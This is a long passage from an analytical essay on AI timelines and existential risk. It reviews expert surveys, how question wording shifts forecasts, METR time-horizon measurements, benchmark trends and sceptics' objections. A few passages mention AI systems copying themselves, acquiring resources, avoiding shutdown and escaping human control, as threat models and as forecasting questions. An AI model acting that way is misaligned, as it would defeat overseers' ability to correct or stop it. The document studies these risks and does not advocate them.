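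## Surveys and forecasts of experts

Both sides of the dispute have surveyed people who build AI systems about whether superintelligence is a long way off. Such surveys can be used to test the common claim that only outsiders take the danger seriously, and repeated surveys can show how stable the experts' opinions are. They can't establish when superintelligence will arrive, because no respondent has seen a superintelligent system.

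### The 2016 poll and the meaning of "foreseeable"

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, sent its Fellows a question written by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The Fellows are a small group elected for distinguished work. The question gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 193 Fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. In an *MIT Technology Review* article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable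 horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied in the same magazine that November. They rightly disputed that "more than 25 years" means beyond the foreseeable horizon. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 3000, and 2045 is within the lifetime of most people now alive. Etzioni's question also did not mention danger, so the answers could not support the article's title. The poll's best evidence that superintelligence is far off is that a quarter of respondents answered "never", although that was only 20 people.

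### A decade of surveys by AI Impacts

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It released the latest results in September 2026, summarising them in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He adds that most of them were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that companies invented the worry to sell their products.

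The answers were about two years old when AI Impacts published them. Alexander's guess that the figures would be higher now is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. It is also hard to tell whether concern rose between 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question, so "more than half" may be a real increase or hardly any change.

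The main question about dates in the series is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than AGI and close to superintelligence, though a machine could clear it with only a slight lead over people at each task. A second question is when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the dates by which the pooled answers reached a 50% chance in the first three surveys.

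| Fieldwork | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in little more than one. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that shorter period. A sceptic could say that an estimate that moves so far in response to one product had little basis. A risk researcher could say that the product was informative and the experts responded sensibly. Both may be right. In either case, the 2022 figure is not the field's settled opinion, since the field abandoned it within eighteen months.

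The 50% date also leaves out much of what the respondents said. In the 2023 survey reported by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but also a 10% chance that they would do so by 2027, only four years after the survey. Someone who would insure a house against a 10% chance of fire should care more about the 2027 date than the 2047 one.

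The 2016 survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even and 50% thought it was unlikely to be. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth were therefore close to the majority view among AI researchers at that time, though the survey came before nearly all the estimates of research returns that economists now debate.

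### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The last two columns of the table are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations, in the last column, should therefore be no later than the date for tasks beside it, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses this gap as an example of how much the framing of a question can change experts' answers.

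Nobody has established why the gap is so large. One likely reason is that the two questions made people think about different things. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine performing surgery may find full automation harder to imagine than someone who has read an abstract sentence about tasks. The word "occupation" may also make people think of laws, customs and customers' preferences, even though AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

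A smaller difference in wording also affects the dates. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. People given fixed years tend to give later forecasts, although someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions. The published dates combine the two halves, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so they are a compromise between groups that disagree only because of the form of the question. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the result "full of contradictions".

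AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis, pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It reports that experts see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline figure from the same survey, which uses only one of the two wordings, is a 50% chance by 2047. Giving weight to both wordings can therefore more than halve the estimated probability for the late 2040s.

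Quoting a single year from these surveys can mislead, whichever side does it. Someone could quote 2047 to cause alarm or 2116 to reassure, and either way would be reporting the opinion of the same 2,778 people. The contradiction doesn't show which date is closer to the truth, because respondents could resolve it by moving either one. But even the later date gives little support to the strong form of the remoteness objection, because it is less than a century after the survey, and Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars relied on a wait of hundreds of years.

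### Newer panels and polls

Most respondents to a survey for AAAI's Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which reported in March 2025, held a view similar to Ng's more specific claim that human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is good evidence that many AI researchers thought AGI would require new ideas. It is poor evidence about dates, since a respondent could also have expected somebody to have those ideas within five years. It is also unclear what counts as a "current" approach, because developers change their training methods every year, and two people looking at the same new system could disagree about whether it is a scaled-up version of the old one.

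The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by questioning the same experts repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry and on policy. In 2025 the panel's median member expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century", but members disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30% or less. (An OpenAI model has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.) Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the results and contrasts the panel with the leaders of AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

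That summary also says that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of the panel's fastest scenario by 2030, repeating a mistake the institute itself had made. The institute had asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched the facts. It corrected the wording of its report after criticism from a blogger called titotal, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. A predicted share can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but no expert would think the scenario had any chance of being the majority's verdict. The average would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance of an acceleration so clear that the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario, and expected nobody to choose it otherwise. We can't tell from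 the published number which of these the experts believed.

In its next major survey on dates, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals better than nine in ten of their colleagues, across mainly non-physical occupations. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the definition also requires AI to do this in 90% of such work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events.

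The forecasters gave both dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century. If an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of that and gives a median of 2050, half of the 80% falls before 2050. The expert's overall probability of arrival by 2050 is therefore 40%, and it reaches 50% only later. An expert who thinks there is only a 40% chance of arrival this century could also answer 2050, which would imply a 20% chance by that year. The medians therefore describe when the forecasters expect this kind of AI if it comes by 2100, and they understate the doubts of anyone who thinks it may not.

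The same panel expected much faster progress on a narrower measure. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected a system to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at that success rate was an hour and a half. METR added a new model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

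The median forecast for an AI system that can reliably do a day's programming was about twenty years earlier than the median forecast for one that outdoes very good professionals in nearly all desk work. This gap could reflect a reasonable judgment about how unevenly machine abilities develop, as Pinker's argument about observation and experiment would suggest. It could also mean that the experts hadn't thought through how reliable programming would affect AI research. We can't tell which from the medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

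Differing definitions also explain some of the gap between this panel's forecasts and much bolder ones. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A forecaster who says 2027 and one who says 2050 may be predicting different things. Definitions are less able to explain why experts told Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year, since superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI on any definition. But "may arrive" can describe a small probability, and journalists have good reason to seek out experts who have dramatically changed their minds.

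People who work at AI companies expect AI to do more, and sooner, than other people do. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own staff and a sample of American adults, and it published the comparison in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public, even though the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The staff know about systems that the public hasn't seen, which is a reason to give their view some weight, but their decision to join the company and their shares in it are reasons to discount it.

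Some recent evidence concerns what experts want to happen rather than what they predict. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing it. Because a petition records only those who agree, it can't show what share of employees holds this view. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the AAAI panel's earlier survey, about 70% had opposed a proposal to halt AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. Some of the apparent change may come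 from the questions and the samples, since slowing down is a milder step than a halt and the surveys questioned different people. Somebody may also favour slowing down because of lost jobs or cyberattacks and have no opinion about superintelligence.

Surveys have measured support for safety research over a longer period. In 2016, 47% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% did in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, and Alexander puts the 2024 figure at 72%. The 2019 survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who worries only about self-driving cars could want more of it. The figures are evidence against the claim, which is part of the transfer objection,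 that most AI researchers regard present safety work as useless. But they don't show that these researchers expect the work to apply to superintelligence.

### Who answers, and what a 5% chance means

The most quoted result of the AI Impacts surveys is the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2023 it was 5% in two versions of the question and 10% in a third, which specified human inability to control AI. Critics have disputed these estimates on several grounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the questions and points to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. On this view, people concerned about AI wrote the questions, and others who shared their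 concern were more likely to respond.

Grace answers these criticisms at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote individually to about 20,000 authors in 2023, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and paid participants. The response rate was 15%, whereas researchers who study surveys would expect about 10% from a mailing of that size, and a comparable survey of AI researchers achieved 4%. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents also answered a question about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example.

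Unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. Grace's best reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A long-standing fear of AI can't be why these people took part. Only about one in ten respondents said the subject was a particular interest. The known differences between groups also wouldn't all bias the results in the same direction. Women were less likely than men to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had done their first degrees in Asia were also less likely to respond but expected AI sooner and thought it more dangerous.

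This reply answers the charge of bias well, but if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. Five per cent is a natural answer from someone who thinks something is unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out. Grace notes that respondents who have thought a great deal about the matter give similar or somewhat higher numbers. That is somewhat reassuring, although people who think a subject is dangerous are also more likely to spend time on it.

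If every researcher who did not reply to the survey would have put the danger at zero, the true median would also be zero. Even then, well over a thousand published AI researchers would put the danger at 5% or more, since about half of the 2,778 respondents did. The survey therefore refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace says the main reason for asking researchers is to refute that claim, and she describes the forecasts as rough estimates that nobody should treat as highly reliable.

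A survey at the other extreme shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security, most of them leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered questions about the same subjects. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They are experts in the sense that they have studied the risk most, but they also entered the field because they thought the risk was high, and the survey can't separate the effect of study from that of self-selection.

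On funding, Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which makes bias less likely. Readers have to take the first point partly on trust, but a sceptic doesn't need to rely on it, because AI Impacts publishes its questions and a team with different funders could repeat the survey.

A harder problem is that people who answer 5% may not mean it. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many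 respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny probability. She also points out that only one study has found the effect. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, just as asking for a percentage may raise them. People's estimates of such an unfamiliar risk evidently depend heavily on how the question is asked, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the lower figure to the higher one.

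The survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. Reporting the result as a 5% chance that AI kills everybody therefore overstates it, as Grace concedes.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and a critic of the movement behind much AI safety work, objects more generally that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, which quotes Torres, also cites research from 2012 that found experts no better than the public at long-range predictions about AI. Torres concludes that there is no need to panic. But a poor record makes forecasts less certain in both directions, so it doesn't support later dates. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.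 Almost everyone underestimated it*. Sceptics also can't dismiss researchers' fears of extinction on the ground that experts can't predict, and still cite the AAAI panel's doubts about scaling.

### Why informed people disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and keep running, which underlies the fourth premise. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts.

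The survey measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so it can't establish that sceptics are unconcerned because they haven't done the reading, though risk researchers will be inclined to interpret it that way. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Concern was also common among respondents, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

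*Why They Disagree*, which Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak posted in December 2025, analyses the arguments about AI risk that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each speaker's reasoning into definitions, facts, claims about causes and moral values. On existential risk, they found that speakers disagreed little about values and mainly about causes. Some thought that the behaviour of a complex system follows from its design, so careful engineers can make it safe, while others thought that it emerges in ways its designers can't foresee. The sample is small and includes only podcast guests, and the language models may have made muddled reasoning look clearer than it was. Still, a similar division appears between Pinker, who tends to write about AI as something that engineers build to a specification, and MIRI, which writes about it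 as something that developers grow and don't understand.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested whether a long discussion would bring people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical closer together. There were 22 participants, half from each side. The concerned participants were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After reading and debating each other's arguments, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side had moved much towards the other, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments was not the main cause of their disagreement.

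The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, and their forecasts about AI in the next few years were fairly similar. Their forecasts of harm were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because the institute changed the period and the outcomes together, it is impossible to tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Still, a person who sees a 30% chance that AI will eventually do humanity severe harm regards the danger as real. In many cases, the sceptics' position seems to have rested mainly on the beliefs that the danger is remote and that people are hard to wipe out quickly.

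The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point on average. That average includes the case in which no such system appears, which would change the sceptics' estimates little because it fits what they already believe, so a positive finding could move them much further.

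## Measured progress and the record of past predictions

When Ng dismissed the danger in 2015, no AI system could carry out a long task by itself. Most of what researchers measure has improved quickly since then. This progress does not support the remoteness objection, so sceptics now tend to argue that the measurements leave out what matters.

### The length of the tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon, which the forecasters of spring 2026 had to predict, is the best-known measure. To construct it, Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours.

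The researchers then timed skilled people with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable time. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so an AI agent that succeeds half the time is not obviously less reliable than the people who were timed.

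Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted its results to the curve

probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the length of the task and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability: σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). They chose *h* and β separately for each agent to match its results as closely as possible. For a task of length *h* the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

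The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Readers often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of about that length GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

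GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Between those models the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. Going from o3's horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires six and a half doublings, which would take until around the end of 2028 at the older rate and until the summer of 2027 at the newer one.

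METR has since had trouble finding tasks that are long enough. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set had times from real people. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

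### Paid projects and mathematics

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent they tested scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

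This is a striking rise for thirteen months, and it is harder to dismiss than a rise on puzzles. But the index counts both near misses and useless results as failures, so part of the jump could come from many projects reaching the pass mark at about the same time. Freelance projects also start with a brief and end with something a judge can inspect, while much office work has neither, because people spend a good part of it finding out what needs doing.

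In mathematics, at least, AI systems can now do what the best people had tried and failed to do for generations. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI. In the same month AI-written proofs established that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

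### AI systems in AI research

The growth models depend on AI research in particular. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on one part of that work, choosing which experiment to run next. On each of eight open-ended research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

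The score measures savings in computing power, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half as much experimental computing scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is fairly secure, but the size of that lead is uncertain. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

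In the same experiment, the best models show no acceleration when measured by the quality of their final results instead of the computing saved, and the doubling time is 14.6 months. Recent models need far fewer experiments to reach a given standard, but the highest standard models reach has risen at the same pace as before.

TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose a good one, which is a large part of research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

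METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of how much a better model helps a person. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Because METR assigned the models at random, the models probably caused the difference. But the participants all worked on the same task, and it was one where timing the program is enough to show whether an idea has worked.

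In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its models had led 26% of its research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by its models. The share of work led by AI does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the research that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking the results.

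METR tried to measure the overall effect from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. The remaining evidence includes a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, but nothing decisive about its cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

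The blogger nostalgebraist offers a good rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, with Anthropic about a year behind. If so, progress has settled at a faster but steady pace, and we shouldn't expect the speedup to cause further acceleration. METR may have seen evidence against this in the redacted material, but readers can't check that for themselves.

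METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This is a more modest view of progress in automation than talk of an intelligence explosion might suggest.

### How well models predict text

All these tests depend on someone's choice of tasks, but pretraining loss avoids much of that choice. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the text that came next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods of building AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. He published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on company code that it had kept out of their training.

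In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and by 17% a year after it.

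The break may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models, and that its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. If the break came from clearing this backlog, it was a one-time gain. The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. Ord suspects that the way the company measured loss produced the shape of the curve, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely.

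Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while time horizons grew very fast. In 2026 loss fell sharply, but two broad capability indices stayed on their earlier trends. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use a longer written answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*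 (2026). Until researchers understand the mismatch, a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss is poor evidence that anything else has accelerated as much.

### The sceptics' reply

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still think superintelligence is remote. The tasks are cleaner than real work, as METR itself says. They are self-contained, the instructions are complete and a program can usually mark the answer. The people METR timed were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" may therefore take somebody who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

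Passing an automatic test is also a lower standard than doing a job well. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave its own staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This result, from the same autumn as the proofs in mathematics, is the best single piece of evidence that models can be much less useful than their test results suggest.

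In a July 2026 note, METR observed that AI agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because people benefit more from extra time and money, which soon stop helping agents. The experiments it cited date from 2024 and 2025, so the budget at which people overtake agents may have changed a lot since then.

The sceptic's more important claim is that progress may not spread to other kinds of task. The most impressive gains have come in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found it on three. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI ability,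 and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

If machines could do much of what people do, we might expect to see it in the economy. Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes mostly from spending on AI. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large".

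These are good reasons to doubt that AI is close to doing most human work today, but weaker reasons to think it will stay that way for long, because a trend can start from a lower level and still rise as fast. If realistic tasks are so much harder that an agent's true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, the difference is 3.3 doublings. That would delay every forecast by 23 months at the older rate of growth and 14 months at the newer one. Even a thousandfold difference would delay them by only about six years and three and a half years, respectively. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", based on features such as novelty and a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, from very different starting points.

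So the sceptic needs to show that messy work improves more slowly, or will stop improving, and there isn't much evidence either way. Even the messier tasks in the 2025 study had answers that a program could score. On test design, where answers are hard to check, the best models have risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", in METR's words, though that trend rests on only two data points.

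The economic evidence is also compatible with superintelligent AI arriving soon. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI and became a larger part of the total. Still, revenue that multiplies several times a year can remain small relative to the American economy until shortly before it becomes large. An AI company could also automate its own research before most other firms had changed how they work, in which case there would be little warning in national productivity figures.

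### Predictions and events

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting what language models would be unable to do. In a 2022 debate, Marcus noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if somebody puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year, could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker observed that models at the time could not work out that somebody who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander traces this attitude to a statement Pinker made in 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

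Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, so they are not a fair sample of everything Pinker has said. The remark about exponential improvement is also too vague to mark as wrong, because it doesn't name a measure. The error was in treating a mistake by the current model as evidence of a limit of the whole approach. Ng made the same error when he argued from translation in 2015. For the same reason, present failures on test design and office work are better evidence about present models than about their successors.

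At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do no more than seven of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of faultless code, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The autumn's mathematical results make the proof task look much easier than it did in 2024. Other tasks, such as writing books of Pulitzer standard, depend on the kind of judgement that is hard to measure. The bet is an imperfect test of Marcus's views on superintelligence, because he could lose without being wrong about it and could win even if AI did seven of the tasks brilliantly.

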